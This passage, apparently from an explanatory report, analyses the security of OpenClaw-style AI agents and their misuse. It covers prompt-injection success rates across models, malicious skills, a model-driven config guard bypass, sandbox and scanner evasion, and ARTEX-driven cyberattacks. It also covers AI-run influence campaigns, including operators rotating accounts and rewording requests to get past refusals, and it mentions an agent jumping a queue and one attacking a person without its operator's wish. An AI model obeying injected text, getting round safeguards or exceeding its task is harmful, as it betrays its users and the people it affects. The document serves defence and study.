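| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.4% | 55.2% | 52.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.2% | 45.1% | 49.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.9% | 20.2% | 20.9% |
| Average | 53.5% | 51.7% | 34.9% |

SeClaw cut the attack success rate by more than two thirds for GPT-5.4 but barely changed it for Opus 4.6, where it was already low. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, attacks succeeded more often with SeClaw than with OpenClaw, at 71% against 58% on the 100 prompt injection tasks. The researchers attribute this to SeClaw making the model fill in fixed fields when it calls a tool, which led Gemini to enter real passwords it had previously left out. An operator therefore can't judge a harness's security without knowing which model it will run.

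These overall rates include cases other than hijacks. In some of the 146 tasks about leaking data, an ordinary request from the user is enough to expose a password. The prompt injection tasks are closer to what people usually mean by a hijack, and their success rate on OpenClaw ranged from 17% for Opus 4.6 to 67% for Gemini 3 Flash.

A rate of 17% is still high when an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of success, an attacker would have a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once in four attempts, and an 84% chance in ten. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that ignores one message will probably ignore a copy of it, but an attacker can change the wording.

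Opus 4.6 again did badly with scripts, running a harmful one from a skill in 16 of 20 tasks on NemoClaw, compared with 8 of 20 for GPT-5.4. The user had asked the agent to run the script, and Niu and colleagues suggest that Opus follows instructions more faithfully. Newer models have since replaced all five, so the ranking is dated.

### Open installations and malicious skills

SecurityWeek reported that the security company Censys had found 21,639 OpenClaw installations exposed to the public internet on 31 January 2026. By mid-February, AISLE, which looks for flaws in software, had cited a count of more than 42,000 and said that outsiders could exploit 93% of them through their default settings. By April, a figure of 220,000 was circulating. Wang, Tu and colleagues give it as the number of deployed installations, but the title of the HackMag article they cite for it refers to installations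 exposed to the internet. Deployed and exposed installations are very different quantities, so the figure is a poor basis for any claim about growth.

An exposed installation is one that outsiders can reach, though it may still be password-protected. None of these counts measures how many agents were hijacked.

Outsiders also used ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry of skills. According to Auth0's *OpenClaw's Credential Problem Is Not a Secrets Problem*, researchers found 341 malicious skills there in early 2026, and by February the count had passed 800, or about 20% of the registry. The campaign mainly targeted a file where OpenClaw kept every API key in plain text and any skill could read it. Niu and colleagues put the number of malicious skills at more than 1,184 by June. On 25 June, *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported further finds, including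 two that stole information from Macs.

These are counts of uploaded skills, not of victims. Wang and colleagues' survey cites a Cisco figure that 26% of about 31,000 public agent skills had at least one vulnerability. That figure measures something different, because a vulnerable skill may come from an honest author who made a mistake.

### The audit and version 2.0

OpenClaw's developers have fixed many security flaws. In *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, OpenClaw's founder says the project received 1,309 security advisories on GitHub between 10 January and 30 April 2026. It published 535 of them and closed 746 as invalid. Of the 109 marked critical, it published 14. The total therefore overstates the danger, but more than 500 valid advisories in under four months is still a lot for a program that people trust with their email.

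In September, the project announced the results of an audit by the security company Trail of Bits. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the announcement, lists 24 confirmed flaws, 2 of high severity, 16 medium, 6 low and none critical. The developers fixed all the actionable ones in version 2.0 and in an extended-support release. In several flaws, the software failed to carry permissions through a multi-step request. In others, it checked one resource and then acted on another, or let a running task continue after the operator had withdrawn its access.

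The audit was part of Patch the Planet, a programme run by OpenAI, which employs OpenClaw's founder and supports the project. Readers therefore have reason to be somewhat cautious about how the project presents the results, but less reason to doubt the flaws themselves, since Trail of Bits' engineers reviewed what the AI tools found. The absence of critical flaws is a good sign for the code, but it is little evidence about prompt injection, which OpenClaw's security policy does not count as a vulnerability if the agent stays within its permissions.

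Version 2.0 also drew criticism for its default settings. TechSpot reports that sandboxing is still off unless the operator turns it on. The new version hides passwords and keys when an operator enters them, so they never reach the chat history or the model, and it can use the password manager 1Password. This protection is separate from any encryption on disk. Auth0, which sells identity software, argues that encryption would not have solved the original problem. It recommends delegated access, in which a service gives the agent limited permission to act for the user.

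The founder defends OpenClaw by saying that it is for "one trusted person per agent", and that anyone who shares an agent with people they don't trust also shares its tools. In the same post, the founder complains that Shapira and colleagues switched off safeguards and ran the agents without a sandbox in their laboratory test of live agents, then presented the failures as what users get by default. The complaint about the safeguards is reasonable, but the one about the sandbox is weak because the default settings don't include one either.

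The rule of one trusted person also leaves much of the problem unaddressed. Even if only Marta gives her agent orders, it still reads email from a thousand contacts and anyone else who has her address.

### What a patch can fix

Developers can fix a control panel that lets strangers in. AISLE notes that in January 2026 the project ended open access by default and began requiring new users to pair with the agent first. The flaws the audit found were also ordinary bugs in permission checks, each of which a developer can correct and test.

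Some bugs matter mainly because the model can be fooled. OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes*, an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes a list of settings that the model was not supposed to change. The developers maintained the list by hand, and it missed some settings they added later. A prompt injection could therefore get the model to make lasting changes to how the agent ran commands or connected to the network. A complete list would prevent those changes, but a hostile email could still fool the model.

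No comparable patch exists for the way models read text. For an agent to handle an email, the harness has to show it to the model, and the model has to interpret what the sender is asking for. The tests show that better models and checklists both make hijacks much less likely, but they don't bring the rate to zero as a bug fix normally would.

Whether malicious code in a skill succeeds depends on the agent's design. Niu and colleagues tested skills that contained a plugin, which is code that runs inside the gateway. The malicious plugins succeeded every time on OpenClaw and NemoClaw, with every model. They never succeeded on SeClaw because it doesn't load plugins that come with skills, including useful ones.

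### Sandboxes

A sandbox can stop a malicious script from reaching files outside it. But many of the worst outcomes in the live test involved services the operator had connected on purpose. An agent in a perfect sandbox can still email a medical file to a stranger if it has access to both the file and the mailbox.

Niu and colleagues' results also suggest that isolation alone does little to stop attacks. NemoClaw's separate user accounts lowered the average attack success rate by only 1.8 percentage points. SeClaw lowered it by 18.6 points, but it combines a sandbox with many other measures, and much of the drop came from removing features. Niu and colleagues give no separate figure for the sandbox.

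Sandboxes can also fail. OpenClaw's developers have fixed several ways to bypass theirs, and Trail of Bits warns that a virtual machine alone can no longer be assumed to contain a sufficiently advanced agent. Turning on the sandbox is still sensible for anyone who installs skills written by strangers, because without it the code can access everything on the computer.

### Vetting skills

OpenClaw now scans ClawHub's skills with VirusTotal, which detects malicious files, and with tools from NVIDIA and Tencent that look for risks specific to agents. Scanning should catch careless attackers and copies of known malware, but it is less dependable against skilled attackers. Trail of Bits reports that its researchers got past ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners on skills.sh, another skill site.

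ClawHub's automatic scan also wrongly flags skills by honest authors. In one month of spring 2026, the ClawHub team closed more than 700 moderation issues, and about 460 were appeals from these authors. If the developers make the scan stricter to catch more malware, they will probably get more appeals.

The evidence is better for limiting what a skill may do after installation. SeClaw's restrictions on skills cut the success rate of the attacks they target by 28 percentage points. Its filter for hostile input cut the success rate of prompt injection by only 6 points, and its checks on memory had almost no effect.

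### Separate accounts

OpenClaw's founder advises companies to use separate agents and credentials wherever the level of trust changes. The security company CertiK recommends running the agent under its own account without administrator rights, and suggests that people without technical knowledge wait for safer versions. Neither source measures how much this helps. NemoClaw's result is not a fair test of the advice, because NemoClaw separates parts of the same agent, while the advice is mainly to limit what the agent can access.

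Marta could give her agent its own email address and forward only messages about classes. A hijacker could then read those messages and send spam from the new address, but could not reach her thousand contacts or her old mail. She could also use one agent to read messages and another to change bookings. The first could send only a name and a date in a fixed form, and the second would never see the original emails. A hostile email could still cause a false booking, which Marta could correct in a minute. She would also have to answer by hand every message that did not fit the form.

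## Use of agents for cyberattacks

An operator can use an agent to break into, disrupt or steal from computer systems without their owners' permission. Separate accounts and approval prompts don't prevent this, because they protect the operator. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes threats to an agent from threats through it. An operator's cyberattack is a threat through the agent. So is a hijack in which an outsider uses Marta's agent to rob her contacts, although in that case Marta is also a victim.

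Permission separates a legitimate attack from a criminal one, since companies pay penetration testers to attack their systems and report the weaknesses. A tester and a criminal can give the same agent the same instructions, and the model cannot reliably distinguish between them. Many of the agents used in the 2026 attacks were originally published for authorised testing.

### What attackers might gain

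Public warnings tend to treat three claims as one, though any of them could be true without the other two. The claims are that agents let unskilled people carry out attacks, that they let skilled people attack more targets, and that they find attacks nobody could have carried out before.

To show that agents help unskilled people carry out attacks, investigators need to know what those people could do without an agent. A trial could measure this by asking novices to break into a practice network and letting only half of them use an agent. In a real case, the best clue is often how the attacker behaves when the agent is no help. For example, an unskilled attacker may abandon a target that an expert would have kept working on.

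To test whether agents let a group attack more targets, investigators would need figures from before and after it began using them, such as how many organisations it attacked in a month or what each attempt cost. Investigators rarely have the earlier figures, and they hear only from victims who noticed the attack.

To show that an agent had used a new kind of attack, investigators would need evidence that the agent itself discovered a weakness or method unknown to defenders. Speed is not evidence of this, because an agent can also carry out known attacks quickly.

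### The first large cases

Anthropic reported the first large case in November 2025. A group that the company believed was sponsored by the Chinese government had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. The group breached a few of its targets, and Anthropic closed the group's accounts.

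The 80% to 90% figure is hard to interpret because it depends on what counts as work. An agent may make thousands of requests while a person makes a single decision about which bank to attack, and that decision may matter more than all the requests. According to ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, Anthropic admitted that Claude had made up usernames and passwords and presented public information as secret. The attackers therefore had to check its results, which must have used up some of the time they saved. A state-sponsored group presumably had capable hackers already, so the case is better evidence that agents help skilled hackers attack more targets than that they help beginners carry out attacks.

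In February 2026, Amazon disclosed an attack on FortiGate devices, which guard the edge of company networks. Krebs on Security reports that a Russian-speaking attacker used several commercial AI services to break into more than 600 of them in at least 55 countries over five weeks. One AI service did most of the planning and wrote the tools, and the attacker consulted another when stuck inside a particular network. Amazon judged that the attacker had limited technical ability, and noted that they moved on to easier targets whenever they met a well-defended one.

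That behaviour makes this fairly good evidence that AI helps unskilled attackers. But nobody knows how many devices the same person would have broken into with ordinary hacking software. The owners had also left basic protections off, so the attacker did not need much skill.

### ARTEX

Both of these attackers relied on commercial AI services. By August 2026, other attackers were using ARTEX, an open-source harness described in the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026). The operator states a goal in ordinary language, and a team of agents plans the steps and carries them out with little further human involvement. ARTEX has no model of its own. It can connect to Claude and GPT, but cheap Chinese models are the most common on the attackers' installations that researchers have analysed.

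A developer using the name Autumn-27, who said ARTEX was for authorised testing, released it in July and withdrew it on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies remain in circulation. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* that the developer denied any responsibility for crimes committed with it.

Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that have used the tool "to accelerate their existing workflows". *Microsoft Says Chinese and North Korean State Hackers Are Now Running AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four are Chinese and two are linked to North Korea. According to *FBI warns AI can carry out cyberattacks in hours* (Okeke, 2026), Microsoft found that a group it tracks as Storm-0940 used ARTEX to make more than 151,000 failed login attempts, at times 2,900 a minute. The article also reports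 a separate Microsoft finding that an AI agent took a company's data within five minutes of its first search.

The table compares these campaigns. For the ARTEX cases, its account of how much of the work the agent did is based on the FBI's general description of the tool.

| Attacker | Targets | Agent's share of the work | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group linked to the Chinese state, 2025 | About 30 organisations | 80% to 90%, by Anthropic's estimate | Broke into a small number |
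| Russian-speaking attacker, early 2026 | FortiGate devices in 55 or more countries | Planning and writing tools | Broke into more than 600 devices |
| Criminals seeking money, using ARTEX | South Korean financial institutions | Most steps after a person set the goal | Took personal data of about 67,000 people |
| Attackers using ARTEX | Customers of ConnectWise's cloud backup service | Most steps after a person set the goal | Reached, or tried to reach, more than 2,250 further organisations' systems |
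| Storm-0940, using ARTEX | Online accounts | Most steps after a person set the goal | More than 151,000 failed logins |

The wording in the ConnectWise row is uncertain because two versions of the FBI's alert differ. The FBI's alert states that the compromise "enabled access to" more than 2,250 tenants (separate customer areas within a shared cloud service). In the version that Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprinted six days later, the compromise "resulted in attempted sign-ins" to them. Attempted sign-ins can fail, so the attackers could have entered far fewer than 2,250 organisations.

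Reports give less detail about other targets. The Bureau of AI's *Microsoft said Chinese and North Korean state hackers*, an entry in an incident database, links ARTEX to campaigns against Indian financial institutions, the British web address registrar 123 Reg and the European Commission.

The FBI writes that ARTEX lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against many targets at once. Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026) similarly finds that such tools lower the skill an attacker needs. This is plausible, since typing a goal is easier than learning to hack, but a novice who can start the tool may not succeed with it. The users Microsoft names are experienced state-linked groups speeding up what they already did, so their cases support the claim about more targets but not the claim about lower skill.

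ThreatBeat quotes Brett Leatherman, the head of the FBI's Cyber Division, as saying that AI gives many mid-tier criminal groups the kind of capabilities that states have. These groups already know how to attack and mostly lack staff, a shortage that agents are well suited to make up for.

### The rise in autumn 2026

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency attributed the rise to freely available hacking frameworks combined with either cheap, capable open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). It named ARTEX as the main framework at the time, listed five others, and expected the tools in use to change over time. Some attacks caused downtime, and others gave the attackers a foothold inside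 a network (Faisal, 2026, *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*).

On 5 December, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) extended its earlier alert about ARTEX to all such tools. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI.) The FBI warned of "largely automated" campaigns since at least October against government, law enforcement and other critical sectors around the world. Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) notes that the FBI identified no victims or culprits and announced no arrests. It also reports that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

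In "largely automated" attacks, people still pick the targets and supervise the runs, according to ThreatRoundup (2026), so the term does not mean that the agents chose to attack. ThreatRoundup also notes that the FBI gave no count of incidents.

AI-assisted attacks can increase without an increase in attacks overall. For example, a criminal group might replace its old scripts with ARTEX and attack the same number of companies as before. The NCSC's finding is therefore good evidence that attackers adopted agents, but weaker evidence that they attacked more often.

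Counts of ARTEX installations don't show how many are used for attacks. The FBI cites more than 1,600 control panels that researchers could reach over the internet in early November. ThreatRoundup cites a count of 8,427 in data collected between 1 June and 24 November, 90% of which first appeared after the developer had withdrawn the code. Some installations belong to researchers and professional testers, and curiosity after the news coverage may explain part of the surge.

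### Old weaknesses at a lower price

In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, the NCSC says that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited was new, and that the agents' tools gave attackers nothing they could not already get. The agents worked faster, searched more exhaustively, adjusted quickly after failures and were cheap to run in large numbers.

Agents can do a great deal of harm just by making existing kinds of attack cheaper. Suppose one target in a thousand has a weakness that an attacker can use, and checking a target by hand costs $50 of labour. Each success then costs $50,000. If an agent checks a target for 50 cents, each success costs $500. This makes it profitable to attack small firms whose data would fetch $5,000, far less than the cost of a success by hand.

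The same arithmetic explains why the NCSC emphasises ordinary precautions, which it says can prevent "nearly everything" it has seen. If nine in ten of the weak targets fixed their problem, only one target in 10,000 would remain vulnerable. Each successful attack with an agent would then cost $5,000 instead of $500, and attacking the small firm would no longer be profitable. However, organisations have had this advice for years, and many have not followed it. The NCSC's finding also covers only the attacks it saw, in which attackers with cheap, noisy tools were probably looking for easy targets.

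The NCSC had earlier forecast that by 2027 AI would almost certainly make attackers better at exploiting known flaws in systems without the latest updates. The autumn attacks fit that forecast. The NCSC also expected the most significant development to be AI that finds and exploits software flaws, and the evidence for this comes mainly from tests.

On 1 December, the NCSC reported that two AI models had solved the hardest simulated network that the UK's AI Security Institute had built for hacking tests. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* explains that the institute had not planted a flaw, so recognising a standard exercise would not have been enough. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* treats the result as a reason for every organisation to reassess its risk.

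The test shows that some models can now find their own way into a difficult system. However, an attacker may not have access to those models, and a simulated network has no staff who might notice and respond. The OpenClaw agent that jumped the queue for a gym class showed the same ability on a small, everyday scale. The evidence that agents can find attacks nobody could find before is therefore much stronger than the evidence that criminals use them this way. The NCSC found that attackers used nothing new in the autumn of 2026, but this is a poor guide to what they will do once comparable models are cheap.

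### How investigators recognise an agent

The best evidence comes from records on the systems attackers used, which can show what a person asked for and what the agent did alone. Anthropic could examine attackers' Claude sessions because they ran on its own service. The FBI has described scripts on attackers' servers, and researchers have analysed ARTEX installations that attackers controlled.

A victim usually has only its own logs, which show requests arriving but not who or what decided to send them. The FBI lists signs that point to an agent, including very fast decisions, quick changes to failed requests and immediate use of newly found passwords. ARTEX may also leave its name in file names or in the label a program sends to identify itself to a server.

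Labels are easy to change. The FBI warns that attackers may replace them with reassuring words such as "authorized", and someone could also add "artex" to an ordinary script. Constantin (2026) reports in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* that the FBI's notice also lists 102 internet addresses. Cloud companies reassign addresses, so the FBI advises organisations to check each one against current data before blocking it.

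Speed alone is weak evidence that an AI agent carried out an attack. Password-guessing programs could make thousands of attempts a minute long before language models existed, so Storm-0940's rate of 2,900 a minute would not have shown that an agent was involved. A sensible correction to a failed request is stronger evidence, because a simple script repeats what its programmer wrote. But a skilled person with good tools can also correct requests quickly, and a log may not show whether a person or an agent made the correction.

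Even a fairly accurate test for AI agents can produce misleading totals. Suppose a country records 10,000 automated attacks, 500 of them by agents and the rest by ordinary scripts. A test that recognises 90% of agents and wrongly flags 10% of scripts would flag 450 agents and 950 scripts, so about two thirds of the flagged attacks would be false alarms. If the number of attacks by agents then doubled to 1,000 while the total stayed at 10,000, the number flagged would rise by only 29%, from 1,400 to 1,800.

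Investigators can also miss agents. The NCSC says that current frameworks are noisy and therefore easy to detect, but that future ones might not be. A careful attacker could make an agent look like a person by slowing it down and removing its labels. Known cases may overrepresent careless attackers, which would make the attacks seem easier to prevent than they are.

These doubts apply mostly to national totals and to the share of work that an agent did. They matter less for cases in which investigators had the attacker's own server or the provider's records. How much of the attack an agent carried out hardly matters to a company whose customer data was stolen, because the company has to fix the same weakness either way.

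### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Defenders can use the same abilities to find flaws before attackers do. According to Krebs on Security, Anthropic's Claude Code Security scans a company's code for vulnerabilities and suggests fixes for a person to review. AI tools also helped Trail of Bits find the flaws that OpenClaw's developers fixed in version 2.0.

Software makers are already fixing many more flaws than before. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, as saying that large companies now fix hundreds of vulnerabilities in one update. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers, fixed more than a thousand in one month. As of early November, officials had not seen a matching rise in attacks that exploited such flaws. This is consistent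 with the marked rise in attacks reported three weeks later, because those attacks used familiar weaknesses.

Optimists argue that defenders have two main advantages. They can search their own systems first, with full access to the code, while attackers usually have to work from outside. One repair can also protect everyone who uses the software, so when defenders find a flaw first, attackers permanently lose the chance to exploit it.

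The second premise holds only where people install the repair. NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* tells organisations to get ready for many updates that will address decades of neglected problems. Someone has to test and install each one, sometimes on a machine that can't be switched off during working hours. Publishing a repair also helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw.

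Suppose a company installs updates 30 days after their release, and attackers need 40 days to work out how to exploit the flaws the updates fix. The company is protected ten days before the attackers are ready. If AI halves both times, it still has a five-day margin. But if AI cuts the attackers' time to two days and the company's only to 15, attackers have 13 days to get in after each serious update. In that case, finding more flaws makes the company less safe in the short term, even though the software is improving.

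Those who expect attackers to gain more also argue that mistakes hurt defenders more. An attacker's agent can fail at 999 companies and succeed at one, and its operator loses little from the failures. A defender's agent that wrongly shuts down a hospital's records system does the kind of damage an attacker would. The summary of the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* says that defenders can do much with AI but cannot use it in the same way attackers can. David Chismon, the agency's chief technology officer for architecture, expects attackers to benefit more in the short term because autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on.

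The FBI recommends that systems automatically cancel stolen credentials and isolate affected machines, with staff reviewing the decision afterwards. Both steps are fairly easy to undo, so a false alarm is tolerable. For tools that read outside text, such as emails and invoices, the FBI recommends that a person approve any payment or change to records, to protect against prompt injection.

The most important point in dispute is probably how quickly repairs reach working machines. The Linux figures show that finding and writing repairs has become much faster, but not how many servers have installed them. A web browser that updates itself overnight can install a new repair before most attackers have studied it, but a factory controller that nobody can restart until the summer shutdown may stay vulnerable to attack by a cheap agent for months.

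## Use of agents for fraud and disinformation

An operator can also use an agent to deceive people without breaking into anything. Misinformation is any false information that is spread, disinformation is false information spread in order to deceive, and fraud is deception to obtain money or something else of value. If Marta's agent misreads a date and tells her pupils that a class is cancelled, it spreads misinformation. If she has it falsely claim, under invented names, that a rival studio's glazes contain lead, that is disinformation. She committed fraud when she made up a flood and asked for donations. Disinformation depends on the operator's intent, so the attack on Scott Shambaugh was not disinformation if the agent's operator really didn't want it.

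OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) describes ChatGPT users, probably in China, who wrote posts posing as Americans who complained that data centres were raising their electricity bills. The posts linked to legitimate news stories, and the deception was mainly about who was speaking. Researchers call covert campaigns like this influence operations, whether or not their claims are false.

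### What an agent adds to a text generator

A text generator can write a thousand different comments in minutes, but a person still has to run the accounts, read the replies and decide what to post next. An agent can do these jobs too. OpenClaw's messaging channels and lasting memory already provide most of what is needed. It could resume a conversation with a stranger a week later and remember personal details the stranger had mentioned.

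Software Plaza's *Claude AI exploited in global influence campaign using 100+ fake political personas* describes a 2025 operation in which Claude kept fake personas consistent across platforms and languages. A structured record tracked each persona's activity and changing political views. When people accused the personas of being bots, the personas often replied with humour or sarcasm.

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) warns about malicious AI swarms, which it defines as sets of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared objectives while varying what they write, adapt in real time, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. Thousands of these personas could make a fringe opinion look popular, and people might then adopt it because their peers seemed to hold it. The researchers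 call these harms conditional, and expect them mainly where platforms reward engagement and do little to check where messages come from.

The warning assumes that agents are cheap to run, hard to detect, persuasive and able to reach an audience. There is much better evidence that they are cheap to run than that they can reach an audience.

### Cost

In 2023, a developer using the name Nea Paw built CounterCloud, a system that found news articles online and automatically wrote rebuttals to them, with invented journalists and reader comments. It reportedly cost about $400. The developer never released it on the live internet, so nobody learned whether readers would have noticed or believed the articles.

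Others have since run similar systems on real audiences. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes one person in rural Bangladesh who used a program called "fake_news_3.py" to request fabricated news from Claude. Each batch contained 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 prompts for an image generator. The operator produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories to support the Awami League, a party that had lost power in 2024, and rotated through 29 Claude accounts to avoid limits and detection. But the program followed a fixed routine, so it was closer to a scheduled text generator than to an agent.

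An agent that answers individuals costs more because it has to read before it writes. If each reply takes 3,000 tokens of input and 100 of output, it costs 2.8 cents at Fable 5.2's full price. A thousand accounts that each post ten replies a day would cost $280 a day. A person who needed a minute for each reply would take 167 hours, so the agents would do the work of about 21 full-time workers for $13 per worker per day. That is not obviously cheaper than hiring people in a poor country, but a model at a tenth of the price clearly would be.

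Cheap text removes one of the main costs of a disinformation campaign, but operators still have to spend money and effort on fake accounts. A commercial platform for manipulating Malaysian politics, which Anthropic traced to a technology company in Istanbul, ran about a thousand fake accounts on X. It put each one through a warm-up period to look real and regularly changed its internet address. The operators also had to negotiate milder wording when Claude refused some requests, including after it had recognised one document as political defamation.

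### Detection

*How Far Did They Go?* (2026) examines an experiment in which researchers secretly had AI agents argue with people on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. Some of the agents claimed invented identities. The researchers told the forum's moderators in March 2025, after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told users in April. The experiment is good evidence that agents can pass as people in a written discussion. However, a platform has more information for detecting them than readers do, because it can also see when and from where each account logs in.

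Fake accounts on X have also become harder to spot. Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* analyses pro-Russia and pro-China accounts from 2024 to 2026 and finds that they now behave more like humans. According to VPNCentral's *Russian and Chinese Influence Networks Use AI to Look More Human Online*, they post less often and use more varied media. However, an account that posts less spreads less propaganda. The data also leave out any accounts that fooled the researchers' detection method.

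Agents that work together may behave in ways that expose them. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) simulated a social network of 50 agents. Ten had instructions to promote a political candidate and a hashtag. The other 40 stood in for ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter users from the 2020 US election. Half of these 40 were sympathetic to the campaign and half were opposed. In each of 50 rounds, every agent could post, comment, re-share or follow.

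The researchers compared three conditions. In the first, the campaign agents knew only their goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were. In the third, they also met every five rounds to review results and agree on a strategy. The table gives averages over three runs of each condition. Identical behaviour would score 1 on both similarity measures.

| | Goal only | Knew teammates | Planned together |
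|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign agents' re-shares that went to teammates | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Similarity of campaign agents' posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Similarity of what they re-shared | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Re-shares by ordinary agents, per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Comments by ordinary agents, per campaign post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

The agents coordinated nearly as well when they knew who their teammates were as when they planned together. An operator could therefore get most of the benefit of joint planning by listing teammates' names in each agent's instructions.

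The same coordination would make the campaign easier to find. Schroeder and colleagues explain that detectors generally look for accounts whose activity is too similar to be independent. Ordinary agents scored only 0.61 to 0.63 for post similarity and 0.11 for re-share similarity, so the campaign agents stood out in every condition, and more so as they coordinated better. An operator could tell the agents to vary their wording and timing, but this might weaken their coordination.

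Investigators can also catch a campaign through mistakes unrelated to its writing. Anthropic linked about 70 fake news sites to a single account because the sites shared hosting. On one day in September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. Anthropic could also examine the operator's requests to Claude, which it could not have seen if the operator had run a model on their own hardware.

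### Persuasion

According to Schroeder and colleagues, language models have changed people's deep-seated beliefs in laboratory studies. Participants in such studies have agreed to read and answer what the model writes, while someone scrolling through a feed may only glance at a stranger's post. The Reddit experiment is closer to real life, but the analysis of it covers the agents' tactics and not how many people they persuaded.

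In Russia's human-run propaganda campaign on Twitter during the 2016 US election, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think AI could overcome some of the limits of such human-run operations. DiResta (2026) is more reserved in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, writing that AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that it is still unclear whether these campaigns influence public opinion.

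Simulations can't settle this, because their audiences are also language models. In Orlando and colleagues' experiment, an "ordinary user" who adopted the hashtag was a model continuing a profile. *IO Factory* (2026), which presents another simulator for influence campaigns, acknowledges that earlier work has shown both the promise and the limits of such synthetic populations.

A campaign may also succeed without persuading anyone. In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson University discuss their study of Storm-1516, a Russian campaign that invented stories about Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelenskyy. They chose 11 stories about extravagant purchases, each with a word that people had hardly ever used in connection with Zelenskyy, such as "yacht" or "Cartier". They then counted the posts on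 X that mentioned Zelenskyy and contained the word, before and after each story appeared.

On average, each story accounted for about 8% of all posts about Zelenskyy in the week after it came out. Linvill thinks any marketing company would celebrate such a share, and argues that changing what people discuss can matter as much as changing what they think. The 8% comes from a keyword count that includes posts mocking or debunking the story, so it measures attention rather than belief.

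### Reach

Storm-1516 achieved this mainly through influencers, who already had followers and passed the stories to communities inclined to believe them. A new account has no followers, however well written its posts are. More agents can produce more posts, but readers' attention doesn't grow to match. VPNCentral reports that the typical fake account in the Two Six study got one engagement, such as a like or reply, for every 3 to 50 posts. About 15 pro-Russia accounts a year had tens of thousands of followers and got 17 to 22 engagements per post.

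The simulation has a similar weakness. Planning together raised re-shares by ordinary agents modestly, from 0.75 to 1.19 per post, and did not attract a more diverse audience. The simulation also gave the campaign a fifth of all accounts, which would be a very large share on a real platform.

Researchers often rate real influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories. Category One covers activity that stays within the operation's own accounts on a single platform, and Category Two covers the same kind of activity on several platforms. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* describes Category Three as activity on multiple platforms with some signs of reaching authentic audiences.

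| Operation | Main use of AI | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Two China-linked campaigns aimed at the US | Writing posts and comments | One and Two |
| Commercial platform aimed at Malaysia | Building tools to run about 1,000 fake accounts, rewriting news | Two |
| One-person operation in Bangladesh | Writing fake news for livestreams | Three |
| Three operations linked to Iranian state bodies | Planning campaigns and adapting state messages | Three |
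| Russian front organisation in Latin America | Writing internal reports | Five |

The ratings for the two China-linked campaigns come from OpenAI, which found that most posts in one of them attracted little or no observable engagement. The other campaign was about data centres. CyberScoop notes that OpenAI is not neutral in that debate, because it wants to build them, but that its researchers did not claim foreign propaganda was driving the opposition. The Bangladesh rating looks generous, since Anthropic found matching videos on several platforms but no evidence of a wider audience.

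The Latin American operation described in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* is the first Category Five operation the company has disrupted, but AI contributed little to its reach. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors, and OpenAI usually did not see them create campaign material with it. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that local employees who apparently didn't know they worked for Russians produced much of the front's published research.

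The Iranian operation in the same case study placed almost 100 articles under false names in existing publications, which let it reach their readers. Russian state media already had their own audiences. Anthropic found staff and contractors using Claude to write for outlets such as Sputnik and RT. Their output ranged from a Telegram post with about 2,000 views to text that was broadcast on air.

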